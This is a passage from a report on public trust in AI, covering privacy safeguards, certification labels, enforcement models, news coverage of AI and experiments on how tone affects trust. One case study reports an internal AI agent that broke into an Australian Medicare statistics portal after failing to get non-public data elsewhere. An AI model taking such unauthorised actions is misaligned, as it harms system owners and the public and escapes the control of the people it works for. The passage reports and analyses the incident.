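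Being told about the safeguards hardly changed people's answers. In the second experiment, the texts on fairness and on technical security may have had a small positive effect, but it wasn't robust enough for the researchers to rely on. People's earlier attitudes predicted their answers much better, and those who worried about privacy were consistently more negative. In the written comments, one respondent called privacy "the magic word government uses when it suits them". Another had temporarily lost benefits because a computer had swapped a date between the respondent and their mother.

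Everyone, including the control group, had already read that independent experts were raising questions about privacy and data security, and that it isn't always clear why a computer reaches its decision. This matters for the warning effect because the texts about safeguards couldn't introduce a danger that people hadn't thought of. Even under these favorable conditions, the texts barely reassured people. They also offered only promises; the text on legal safeguards, for example, said that the government would establish a legal basis for the projects, not that one existed.

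Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed officials and campaign groups. The officials were optimistic that the right safeguards could make a project trustworthy. The campaign groups paid little attention to the safeguards in any one project and judged government AI by past scandals. The researchers conclude that ethical guidelines won't raise trust quickly, but may be valuable for preventing breaches over many years. GovAI made much the same argument about regulation.

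### Labels for AI

Certification labels have produced the most encouraging results, and the studies of them measure trust in AI systems themselves. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a census-matched sample of 302. They used a real label, the Swiss Digital Initiative's "Digital Trust Label". Companies volunteer for the label, outside auditors assess them against 35 criteria, and an independent committee checks the auditors' report. The label lasts three years, with two further audits in that time.

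The survey described six uses of AI, three with low stakes (recommending music, planning routes, comparing prices) and three with high stakes (diagnosing illness, hiring, approving loans). The label increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it in both cases, but more when the stakes were high. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), in the journal *Psychology and Marketing*, supports the main finding that labels increase adoption of AI by raising trust.

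A company vouches for itself in a privacy notice, while a third party vouches for it through a label. Scharowski and colleagues describe this as moving the consumer's trust from the AI to the certifier, an idea similar to Knowles and Richards's. People in the interviews strongly preferred independent audits. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), a newer interview study, found mixed views, with some participants favouring outside certification and others content for companies to certify themselves.

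The survey's design probably overstates the label's effect. Participants rated AI both with and without the label, so they could see what the researchers were comparing and may have concluded that the label should make a difference. Outside a survey, people would see the label once, among many other badges, with nothing to compare it to.

The label may also increase trust in things nobody has audited. Its criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and the example given for reliability is keeping the service running. A mole-checking app could meet that standard and still miss cancers. Interviewees seem to have noticed the problem, as they said a label could ease their worries about data but found it harder to see how it could show whether the AI performs well. Yet in the survey the label raised trust most in high-stakes uses, including medical diagnosis.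 If a data-protection seal makes a patient more willing to accept a diagnosis, the law's effect has carried over from the data holder to the AI, as the legal argument requires, but the patient's trust is no better calibrated than before.

### Can rules drive out honesty?

Some economists have a deeper objection, that legal enforcement can weaken the honesty it is meant to support. Bohnet, Frey and Huck set out a precise version in *More Order with Less Law* (2001). The paper covers contracts in general, not privacy or AI.

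In their model, a customer decides whether to deal with a company. If she stays away, both get 0. If she deals and the company keeps its word, both get 1. If the company breaks its word, a court holds it liable with probability *p*. In that case the customer still gets 1, and the company gets 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the trial. If the court does not hold it liable, the company gets 1 + *b* and the customer loses *a*.

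Some companies are honest and never cheat. The others care only about money, and they cheat whenever it pays on average:

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + *b*) > 1, which simplifies to *p* < *b*/(*b* + *c*).

A customer who knows that a company will cheat still gains by dealing with it if the court is likely enough to compensate her:

*p* − *a*(1 − *p*) > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *a*/(1 + *a*).

The researchers ran an experiment with *a* = 0.3, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, so the two thresholds were about 0.23 and 0.77.

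| Chance of enforcement | Company that cares only about money | Customer | Honesty over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | Would cheat | Deals only with honest companies | Spreads |
| 0.23 to 0.77 | Cheats | Deals with anyone | Dies out |
| Above 0.77 | Keeps its word | Deals with anyone | Makes no difference |

The last column depends on the assumption that whichever type of company earns more becomes more common. With weak enforcement, customers are careful, so honest companies earn more. With middling enforcement, customers stop caring whom they deal with, and dishonest companies earn more. Customers then all trust companies, even though trustworthy companies eventually disappear. The law therefore crowds out trustworthiness in the model, though people often describe this as law crowding out trust.

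Bohnet and colleagues tested this with 154 participants at Berkeley and Harvard, who played for small sums over nine rounds. The chance of enforcement was 10, 50 or 90 per cent in the first three rounds, depending on the session, and 10 per cent for everyone after that. In the sessions where players changed partners each round, the share of deals that the second player honoured rose from 41 per cent in the fourth round to 77 per cent in the ninth. Players who had started with a 50 per cent chance of enforcement were less likely to keep their word than those who had started with 10 per cent, as the model predicts.

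The title overstates the results. By the ninth round, 35 of the 69 first players were refusing to deal, and only 38 per cent of the possible deals were both made and kept. In the session that began with 90 per cent enforcement, the figure was 86 per cent in each of the first three rounds. People who risked a deal under weak enforcement tended to find honest partners, but strong enforcement led to far more deals. Strong enforcement was in place for only three rounds, so the experiment can't show whether its effect would have lasted.

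Whether a half-enforced privacy law would do this kind of damage depends on conditions that often fail for personal data:

- **Customers must be able to tell honest companies from dishonest ones.** Few people can see how a company handles their data, so weak enforcement wouldn't reward the careful company as it does in the model.
- **The law must compensate the person who was cheated.** A GDPR fine doesn't go to the user whose data the company misused, and she has to claim compensation separately. If she expects nothing, she has no reason to deal with a company she knows to be careless, however often the authorities fine it.
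- **Customers must be free to stay away.** If a clinic takes bookings only through one app, a careless developer keeps its users at any level of enforcement too weak to deter it.

The argument is therefore a poor reason to avoid privacy law, but a better reason to worry about a law just strong enough to make people stop checking.

### What separates reassurance from alarm?

The effect of promising people protection seems to depend mostly on what they already fear. A promise does no harm and may help a little if they already have the danger in mind, but it can backfire if they hadn't considered it. Most Americans in Pew's survey already expected AI to make their personal information less secure, so a message about data protection is less likely to alarm them than, for example, one about hidden bias in hiring software, which many applicants may never have considered.

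A message also draws attention to whatever it lists. Fischer and colleagues found that showing people AI labels nudged their priorities towards sustainability. A label that grades privacy may likewise get people thinking about privacy, which would help companies with good grades and hurt those with poor ones.

Tone matters as well. When Brough and colleagues added signs of goodwill towards customers to a formal notice, the notice no longer lowered trust or interest in buying. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports an experiment with imaginary AI companies that varied in benevolence, standards and guidelines, data quality, reliability and transparency. Transparency and benevolence had the largest effects on trust, larger than following standards.

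This is a problem for the legal argument, because regulators can enforce standards but not a warm tone. A careless company can open its privacy notice with a kind sentence as easily as a careful one can. An audited label is harder to fake, but only if people can tell it from a badge the company designed itself.

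## How do the news media portray AI, and what would balance mean?

Most researchers who have counted news articles about AI have found more favourable stories than unfavourable ones in most places and years. Company announcements were behind many of the favourable stories. These findings contradict the premise of the case for balanced coverage, which is that AI news leans negative. However, coverage became more critical after ChatGPT's release, and North American outlets are more negative about AI than those in China, India and the Middle East.

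These findings come from content analysis. Researchers draw a sample of articles, and people or software sort each one by fixed rules, for example as positive, neutral or negative.

### Coverage before ChatGPT

In 2018, *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen and Nielsen, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives, according to a summary by the Reuters Institute, the Oxford research centre that produced the study (*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*). The products ranged from running shoes to sex robots. Industry supplied a third of the sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Reporters presented AI as a solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely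 asked whether it was the best one.

American newspapers were more evenly split between benefits and risks. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) took a random sample of 399 articles published between January 2009 and September 2018 in five large dailies. Most of the articles came from the *New York Times*. Three trained graduate students coded them. About 53 per cent of the articles mentioned a benefit of AI and 48 per cent mentioned a risk. Sorted another way, 24 per cent mentioned only benefits, 22 per cent only risks, 25 per cent both and 29 per cent neither.

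Those totals hide large differences between topics. Of the 143 articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. None of the 34 articles mainly about threats from AI mentioned only benefits. The newspapers also wrote about job losses, privacy and misuse in more detail than about any benefit, but they were vague about threats to human existence. Mentions of ethics rose from 8 per cent of the articles in 2017 to 27 per cent in 2018, though most reporters raised it only as a general question.

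Coverage elsewhere was much more favourable. Biały and colleagues cite a sentiment analysis of 2,240 articles published in three German newspapers between 2016 and 2021, which classified 86 per cent as positive. They also cite research finding that Chinese state-aligned media almost never mentioned risks. The German figure may be too high if the software scored individual words, because many word lists treat "intelligent" and "powerful" as praise.

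### Coverage since ChatGPT

*The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviews 55 studies published between 2020 and March 2025. Overall, they describe coverage as positive, speculative and focused on the economy. Two found about six times as many AI articles in the six months after ChatGPT's release as in the six months before. The studies agree less about how the tone changed, but several report that it became darker. One found that British coverage of ChatGPT in its first months was sensational and focused more on dangers than benefits, and another found a distrustful tone in the Spanish press. Of the 55 studies, 31 included American or British media, so these findings mostly describe coverage in English-speaking countries.

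*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides the best evidence that news coverage of AI leans negative. The study covers 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the moral of each story and rate its tone. North American stories more often had morals about risk, greed and exploitation, and less often about progress or cooperation.

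To test whether this negative tone was specific to AI coverage, Piper and Pearman also rated 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or appeared in the search by accident, such as stories about Air India. The table shows the share of negative articles.

| Region | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33% | 41% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 13–15% | 15–25% |

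North American outlets were more negative about AI than outlets in the other regions, but they were also more negative about other topics. In all four regions, the AI stories were less negative than the comparison stories. This is evidence against the claim that journalists single out AI for bad press, although the comparison articles aren't a random sample of all news.

Piper and Pearman also say that the general negativity largely explains the cautionary morals. North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to carry a cautionary moral, but only 5.0 points more likely when the researchers compared stories of the same tone. This drop is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems, and weaker than the table, because a story's tone and moral aren't separate. A report about a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice is negative because of what it warns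 about, so comparing only stories of the same tone removes some of the caution they wanted to explain.

Newer counts lean positive again. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, classified 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies by headline and subheading alone. They rated 47 per cent positive, 32 per cent neutral and 21 per cent negative, though business news tends to be the most favourable kind. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3 per cent were positive and 5.1 per cent negative. The media-monitoring company CARMA rated 57 per cent of worldwide coverage in 2025 as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

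The positive share ranges from 18 to 57 per cent in these three counts, which reflects the coding rules more than the news. A strict coder marks most headlines neutral, while a generous one marks a product launch as positive. Some stories don't fit the scale. Vestergaard and colleagues found that stories about companies that don't use AI were rare and often negative. A headline lamenting that Danish firms are falling behind would count as negative towards AI, even though its writer supports AI.

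### Alarm or hype?

People who work on AI often complain that reporters are alarmist. *Dream machine* (2026) blames advertising, which rewards outlets for attention. It argues that journalists skip practical worries such as privacy and copyright in favour of killer robots and mass unemployment, and leave out benefits such as a 30 per cent cut in the time needed to render visual effects. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!*, also think that public fear is out of proportion to what AI can do and that alarmist news language adds to it.

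Many media scholars make the opposite complaint. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen cites two critics who also appear in *Dream machine*: the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who called AI coverage "sensationalised crap", and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented what she calls the "AI panic". Nielsen accepts that such articles exist, but he also cites counts of how coverage evaluates AI, including a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive evaluations. He concludes that reporters tend to follow industry sources and take their claims at face value.

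The counts favour Nielsen on the average article. But an average can hide a great deal, and both complaints are right about some of the news:

- **Topic.** In Piper and Pearman's North American articles, stories involving politics were the most negative, and those involving media, entertainment and law also leaned negative. Stories about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were more positive. Someone who reads the politics pages and someone who reads the business pages could each be right about what they see.
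- **Outlet.** Danish trade magazines were more positive than the national press. In Britain in 2018, right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and bias.
- **Who is speaking.** Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the year before generative AI broke through. The papers were mostly cautious, and they were more upbeat when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.
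- **Year.** Bárbara Farías Mota analysed 6,829 articles from twelve newspapers between 2010 and 2024, half of them in richer countries and half in the global South. Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026) reports that she found two turning points in the political coverage of AI, the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018 and the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Coverage of AI and politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT.

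How often news outlets report particular AI risks also differs between countries. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds significant differences for every kind of risk except privacy and security. So privacy is probably a more consistent theme across countries than most other AI risks.

A single article can also be both alarmist and hyped. A reporter who writes that AI might wipe out humanity also implies that it is extremely powerful. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, and treated its spread as inevitable and only its direction as uncertain. Counting positive and negative articles would miss this framing. João Magalhães,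 one of the researchers, thinks it serves the big technology companies because it leaves little room for people who want to refuse the technology altogether.

### Three meanings of balance

People who call for balanced coverage of AI may want any of three different things:

- **Equal numbers:** as many positive stories as negative ones.
- **Equal space:** both sides of a dispute get similar room within a story.
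- **Proportion:** attention to benefits and harms matches the evidence for each.

Balance is easiest to check if it means equal numbers of positive and negative articles, but that definition is also the hardest to defend. The American newspapers in Chuan and colleagues' sample nearly met it, with 96 articles that mentioned only benefits and 89 that mentioned only risks, but these counts don't show whether any of the articles were accurate. The definition also takes no account of events. If hospitals withdrew three faulty diagnostic systems in one month, an editor who wanted equal numbers would have to find three successes or drop some of the failures.

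Equal space is a more established standard, since reporters learn it as a rule of fairness. Its best-known failure is in climate change coverage. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 news stories about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In 340 of them, the reporter discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming.

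| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to both views | 53% |
| Gave both views but stressed the human contribution | 35% |
| Gave both views but stressed doubt about it | 6% |
| Gave only the view that humans contribute | 6% |

Climate scientists broadly agreed that humans were contributing, so Boykoff and Boykoff treat the 35 per cent as closest to the science. The 53 per cent seemed fair but were misleading, because they gave a small group of sceptics as much attention as the main body of researchers. The gap between newspaper coverage and the science was statistically significant every year from 1990 onwards. Boykoff and Boykoff don't accuse reporters of taking sides. A reporter on deadline usually has neither the time nor the training to check a scientific claim, and quoting someone who disagrees is an easy substitute.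 University of Colorado Boulder (2011) gives a television example from 2009, when the CNN host Lou Dobbs introduced a founder of the Weather Channel as one of "two of the best experts on climate change" for a debate on whether global warming existed.

Boykoff and Boykoff also checked whether newspapers reflected scientists' calls for immediate, mandatory action. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepts their finding about the science but makes a good objection to this part of the study, arguing that it confuses the science with the separate question of what ought to be done. Governments have to weigh costs and values as well as the science when they answer that question, so several views on it deserve a hearing.

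The finding also no longer describes the press. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), by Lucy McAllister, Max Boykoff and others, repeated the exercise on 4,856 articles from 17 newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019. About nine in ten reported the human contribution to climate change accurately, according to Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate*, which suggests that reporters can unlearn the habit.

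Proportionate coverage is harder to judge for AI than it was for climate change, because many of the big questions about AI have no expert consensus to compare the news with. It is well established that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, so giving half an article to someone who denies it would be false balance. But experts disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy, so a reporter who quoted only one camp would mislead readers. Anyone who says that coverage of extinction risk is out of proportion has to defend an estimate of that risk, which critics of "killer robot" stories seldom do.

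### A real failure: the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was working on a task about medical spending. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

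Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Agency staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

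OpenAI wrote that its model had read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords.

The first reports differed in emphasis. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, led with the break-in, while Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, led with the months of silence. Robinson (2026), in *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*, built the story around a comment from Exabeam, a security company, that the case showed the need to monitor AI agents. All three angles were legitimate, but the third also shows that industry can be the main voice even in a negative story. As a security company, Exabeam has an interest in more monitoring.

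The breach was one event, but it produced at least three articles within two days and another in December. A content analysis would probably count most of them as negative, as if AI had failed several times. An editor who wanted equal numbers of positive and negative stories would run a positive AI story for each of these articles. The number of positive stories would then depend on how many follow-ups the paper ran, and readers would learn nothing more about the breach.

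Giving both sides equal space works for part of this story. People disagree about whether OpenAI's delay was excusable and whether Australia needs the AI safety law that its government plans for 2027, so both sides should have their say. Nobody disputes that the agent broke in, so looking for someone to deny it would create a false balance. Equal space also does little to check the most important reassurance, OpenAI's claim that the agent didn't see patients' records. Quoting an angry minister beside that claim doesn't test it, but asking Services Australia what its own investigators found might.

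A proportionate news report would say near the top that the portal was for statistics and that OpenAI had found no sign of access to patients' records, because "Medicare hacked" will make many Australians think of their own medical files. It would also give both delays, OpenAI's 83 days and the government's nine. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". These judgments are consistent, because an incident that does little harm can still show what could go wrong next time, which is why aviation authorities investigate near misses. In this case, an agent that had failed to get into one government body's data went on to break into another's system, and OpenAI took nearly two months to document the break-in.

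How much space the breach deserves is still a matter of judgement. Among "billions" of runs, it can look like a freak event or like the one that somebody happened to find. A single incident doesn't give a rate, so the reporter should ask how many others OpenAI's review found.

No one could have written this version in September, because the government's delays became public only when the minister tabled the documents on 23 November, two months after the first headlines. Readers who followed only the September news would know that OpenAI was slow, but not that a warning about a Medicare system had sat unread in a government inbox for a day and a half.

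## Does the tone of coverage change trust in AI?

A negative article makes people think worse of AI, and a positive one makes them think a little better of it, at least for a few minutes after reading. It is much less clear whether either changes their trust. Only one research team has varied the tone of an article and then measured trust in AI, and the effect depended on how the article described the software. Outside experiments, people's trust has often not changed in line with the tone of the news.

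Researchers have tested the claim that negative coverage lowers trust in AI much more than the claim that more balanced coverage would raise it.

### A single sentence

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested very short messages about AI. In March 2020, 1,936 American adults read a neutral definition of AI and were randomly assigned to four groups. One group also read that some people think AI can make life safer and better and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" message). Another read that some people think AI is dangerous, will disrupt lives and could end humanity (the "Pandora's box" message). A third group read both messages, and a fourth read neither.

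All participants then rated their support for developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the ratings for a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4. The score measures support for AI, which is closer to acceptance than to trust.

| Sentence added to the definition | Average support (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
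| Both | 2.55 |
| None | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The top and bottom rows differ by about 0.17 standard deviations, the only gap in the table that was clearly more than chance. Neither group that read an extra sentence differed detectably from the group that read none.

The group that read both sentences is the closest thing to a test of balanced coverage. Their support was 0.14 points higher than that of people who read only the warning, which fits the media argument. But the gap was not significant under the stricter test the researchers used because they were comparing several pairs of groups. The two sentences were also balanced only in the weaker sense of getting equal space, since nobody had worked out how much weight each claim deserved.

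The team also showed some people pictures of household assistants (an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri), two friendly robots, or the killer machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no difference by themselves, but they did when they matched the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the household assistants with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film machines with the warning. That gap of 0.48 is nearly three times the gap for text alone, though it compares the two most extreme of sixteen combinations.

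### A whole article

Bingaman and colleagues suspected that their sentences were too short to have much effect. In May 2024, other researchers gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article of just over 400 words. Half of the articles praised AI and half warned about it, but both kinds covered the same subjects, including health care, jobs, public safety and education. For example, the positive version said AI would personalise teaching, and the negative version said students might stop learning to write. A comparison group of 1,330 people read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

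The effects were larger this time. On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article made people's expectations of AI's impact on daily life 0.40 points more positive, and the warning article made them 0.80 points more negative. The warning article also slightly increased support for federal regulation and reduced confidence in science in general, while the hopeful article did neither.

It is uncertain whether bad news about AI has twice the effect of good news, because the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article but could not do the same for the comparison group, which had no article to read. If careful readers trust AI slightly less to begin with, this would make the hopeful article's effect look smaller and the warning's effect look larger. The 1.2-point gap between the two articles doesn't have this problem, since the same cutoff applied to both groups. If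 the two-to-one result is right, an equal mix of good and bad news would leave readers trusting AI less than no news at all, which would weaken the case for balanced coverage as a way to build trust.

The published figures show support for developing AI rising by 0.24 points after the hopeful article and falling by 0.67 after the warning. They show the same two numbers for a different question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. One pair may be a copying error, so the figures on expected impact are the better ones to rely on.

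Nobody in this experiment read an article with both sides in it, and nobody was asked whether they trusted AI.

### The experiment that measured trust

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) addressed this question in *Effects of framing and identity cues in science communication*. In August 2025, they had 862 people in Germany read a short news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version emphasized progress, including the benefits to society and the chatbot's role as a helper, while the other emphasized risk, including uncertainty, possible harm and who is accountable.

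The articles also varied in the words they used for the chatbot. Some described it in human terms, such as warmth and empathy, some in machine terms, such as precision and objectivity, and some in neither. This made six articles. Afterwards, the readers answered six questions about trust on a seven-point scale.

The researchers' main result is that the progress article raised trust by 0.43 points, about a third of a standard deviation. This estimate applies only to the articles that described the chatbot plainly, although the abstract presents it as a general effect of the progress frame. The next table gives average trust after each of the six articles, relative to the plain risk article, calculated from the published estimates.

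| How the article described the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article | Effect of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 0 | +0.43 | 0.43 |
| In human terms | +0.28 | +0.31 | 0.03 |
| In machine terms | +0.48 | +0.43 | −0.05 |

Five of the six articles left readers with fairly similar levels of trust, while the plain article about risk left them with less. Adding a few words about precision and objectivity to that article raised trust as much as rewriting the whole article to be optimistic. Averaged over the three descriptions, tone changed trust by about 0.14 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

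Silva Luna and colleagues think the descriptions may have reassured people reading about risks, and were redundant for people reading about progress. That seems plausible. The evidence for the pattern is stronger for the machine terms than for the human ones, where it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The experiment also had no neutral article, so it can't show whether optimism raised trust or warnings lowered it. If only the warnings had an effect, a newspaper couldn't build trust by adding optimistic stories and would have to drop or soften the worrying ones.

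The same team then ran a second experiment that was closer to everyday encounters with AI. They had 868 other people read either a hopeful or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, adapted from the newspaper *taz*. Each person then used a chatbot to learn about an unrelated subject, brain–computer interfaces, and rated that chatbot. The article's tone made no clear difference to trust in the chatbot, with an estimated effect of 0.11 points and a plausible range from −0.11 to +0.32.

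The researchers did find an indirect effect. The worrying article frightened people more, and frightened people trusted the chatbot less. The estimated drop in trust was tiny, about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale. The evidence for this effect is also weaker than the rest, because the researchers assigned the articles at random but not the fear, and people who are easily frightened may distrust chatbots anyway.

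Readers' "AI competence", a score based on their attitudes to AI, their knowledge of it and how much they used it, mattered far more to their trust than what they read. In the first experiment, one extra point on that score went with 0.76 points more trust. This link is partly circular, since a person who already likes AI will score higher on both competence and trust.

The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three-quarters of the participants, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the data. The decision was open and reasonable, but it is a reason for caution about all of these numbers, because many of the people it kept in may not have been reading closely, which would tend to hide real effects.

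### AI news against other science news

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) found much larger differences, which could easily be mistaken for effects of news coverage. The study surveyed 1,491 American adults in March and April 2024, using a panel recruited to represent the population. Half read three paragraphs about advances in AI, and half read three about advances in other science, on the same three broad subjects. Most of the texts came from real science and news sites. After each paragraph, people rated their agreement with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided".

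| Subject | AI text | Other science text | Trust in the AI text's advance, compared with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | Babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations lower |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, in early tests | 0.23 lower |
| Dating | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 lower |

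These gaps are several times bigger than any the tone experiments produced, but the study compared topics rather than tone, and nobody read a more hopeful or more worrying version of the same story. It also can't show that reading about AI lowers trust in AI, because the researchers did not measure trust beforehand or include a group that read nothing.

The topics also differ. A person can decide whether to depend on a chatbot girlfriend, but trusting the finding that dopamine plays a part in love seems to mean little more than believing that the scientists got it right. The source material wasn't neutral either, since the Deutsche Welle piece behind the AI text was about why romance with a chatbot is complicated. We should therefore expect people to have put more trust in brain chemistry.

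The gap in trust was smallest in medicine, which is the fairest comparison because both texts describe a new tool against cancer. But by mistake, people who read about the mRNA treatment weren't shown the source of the text, which may have lowered their trust in the treatment and made the gap look smaller than it should. The gap in medicine was almost entirely among women, who trusted the AI tool about 0.35 standard deviations less than the mRNA treatment. Men trusted the two about equally.

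Nikolova and Angrisani also looked for possible reasons for the gaps by asking people whether each advance frightened them, whether it excited them, whether it could benefit humanity and whether they understood it. In medicine, the answers to these four questions accounted for about 90 per cent of the gap. Excitement accounted for the largest share, as people were less excited by the cancer software. In dating, the largest factor was doubt that chatbot companions do any good. Fear was the largest factor only for language.

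The study is useful to editors because much of the difference between how readers view AI and other science lies in whether they can see the point of it. That depends on which uses of AI a newspaper covers as well as how it writes about them. A newspaper that covered only AI romance in a warm tone might well do less for trust than one that covered cancer screening in a flat tone.

### Does alarm hurt the newspaper?

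In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) studied how AI coverage affects journalism, rather than the more common concern of how it affects AI. They expected journalism to benefit, because readers warned that AI can flood the internet with convincing fakes should feel less sure of what is true and turn to professional reporters who check things.

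In June 2023, 658 people in the Netherlands read one of six articles laid out like those on Nu.nl, a popular and widely trusted Dutch news site. Five were about generative AI and false information:

- a neutral description
- an alarmist version
- a version about what society could lose
- a version about what it could gain
- a "relativising" version, which mentioned both threats and opportunities and played down the threats

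The sixth article, about older workers, was there for comparison.

The result was the opposite of what the team expected. On a seven-point scale, trust in journalism was 0.44 points lower among people who read the alarmist article, and 0.35 points lower among those who read the article about losses, than among those who read about older workers. Both differences are about a third of a standard deviation. Readers of the alarming articles were no less certain than the others when they judged whether news pictures were real or fake.

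The experiment doesn't show that toning down the alarmist article would have helped. The five AI articles did not differ significantly from one another, but with only about 110 readers each, the experiment was unlikely to detect modest differences between them. The relativising article comes closest to what critics of alarmist coverage say they want. Its readers were not significantly less trusting than the comparison group, but they were not significantly more trusting than readers of the alarmist article either. The researchers also compared five articles on five measures of attitudes to journalism. Only two of the 25 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

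If the finding holds up, it creates a problem that people who argue for balanced coverage don't usually consider. Balanced coverage can only reassure people who trust the newspaper, and warnings about AI fakes may reduce that trust even when the warnings are accurate.

### News habits outside the laboratory

Surveys can look at the news that people choose for themselves, but they struggle to show whether the reading or the attitude came first.

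Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) made the best attempt to get round this in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. In autumn 2020, about six months after the one-sentence experiment, they asked 1,205 of the same Americans the same questions about support for AI. After adjusting for earlier support, people who followed technology news nearly every day were about 0.3 points more favourable on the five-point scale than those who followed it less than a few times a month. The researchers attributed this to the content of the news. By their count, 55 per cent of coverage in those months presented AI as social progress and 33 per cent as a Pandora's box.

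That fits the idea that tone matters, since the coverage was positive. But people who are becoming keener on gadgets may start by reading more about them, and controlling for earlier support doesn't rule this out. The link also seems to have depended on people's other habits. In an analysis that allowed for this, the effect of technology news fell to about zero for people who rarely watched science fiction and rarely talked about technology.

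The team also asked people in the first round what came to mind when they thought of AI. Thirteen per cent described some kind of Pandora's box, such as machines taking over or the loss of jobs, 9 per cent described progress, and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, often *The Terminator*. People's descriptions therefore leaned towards dread, even though the coverage leaned towards hope. Either they were remembering the minority of frightening news stories, or their picture of AI came from somewhere other than the news. Knowles and Richards suggest the latter, blaming generations of stories about runaway machines.

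Two more recent American surveys link media habits to attitudes at a single point in time. Li, Zheng and Xu (2025), in *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"*, surveyed 981 adults and found that heavier users of social media and of liberal news outlets had more positive opinions of AI. Trust in AI companies and in science predicted opinions more strongly than media use did. People who knew more about science tended to have more negative views of AI, which counts against the assumption that better-informed readers will be more trusting.

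*In AI We Trust* (2025), which also uses a national survey, is about trust in the people and organisations that manage AI. It reports that the link between media diet and trust differs between liberals and conservatives. If that is right, coverage may not have a single effect on trust. An average effect near zero could hide a rise among one outlet's readers and a fall among another's.

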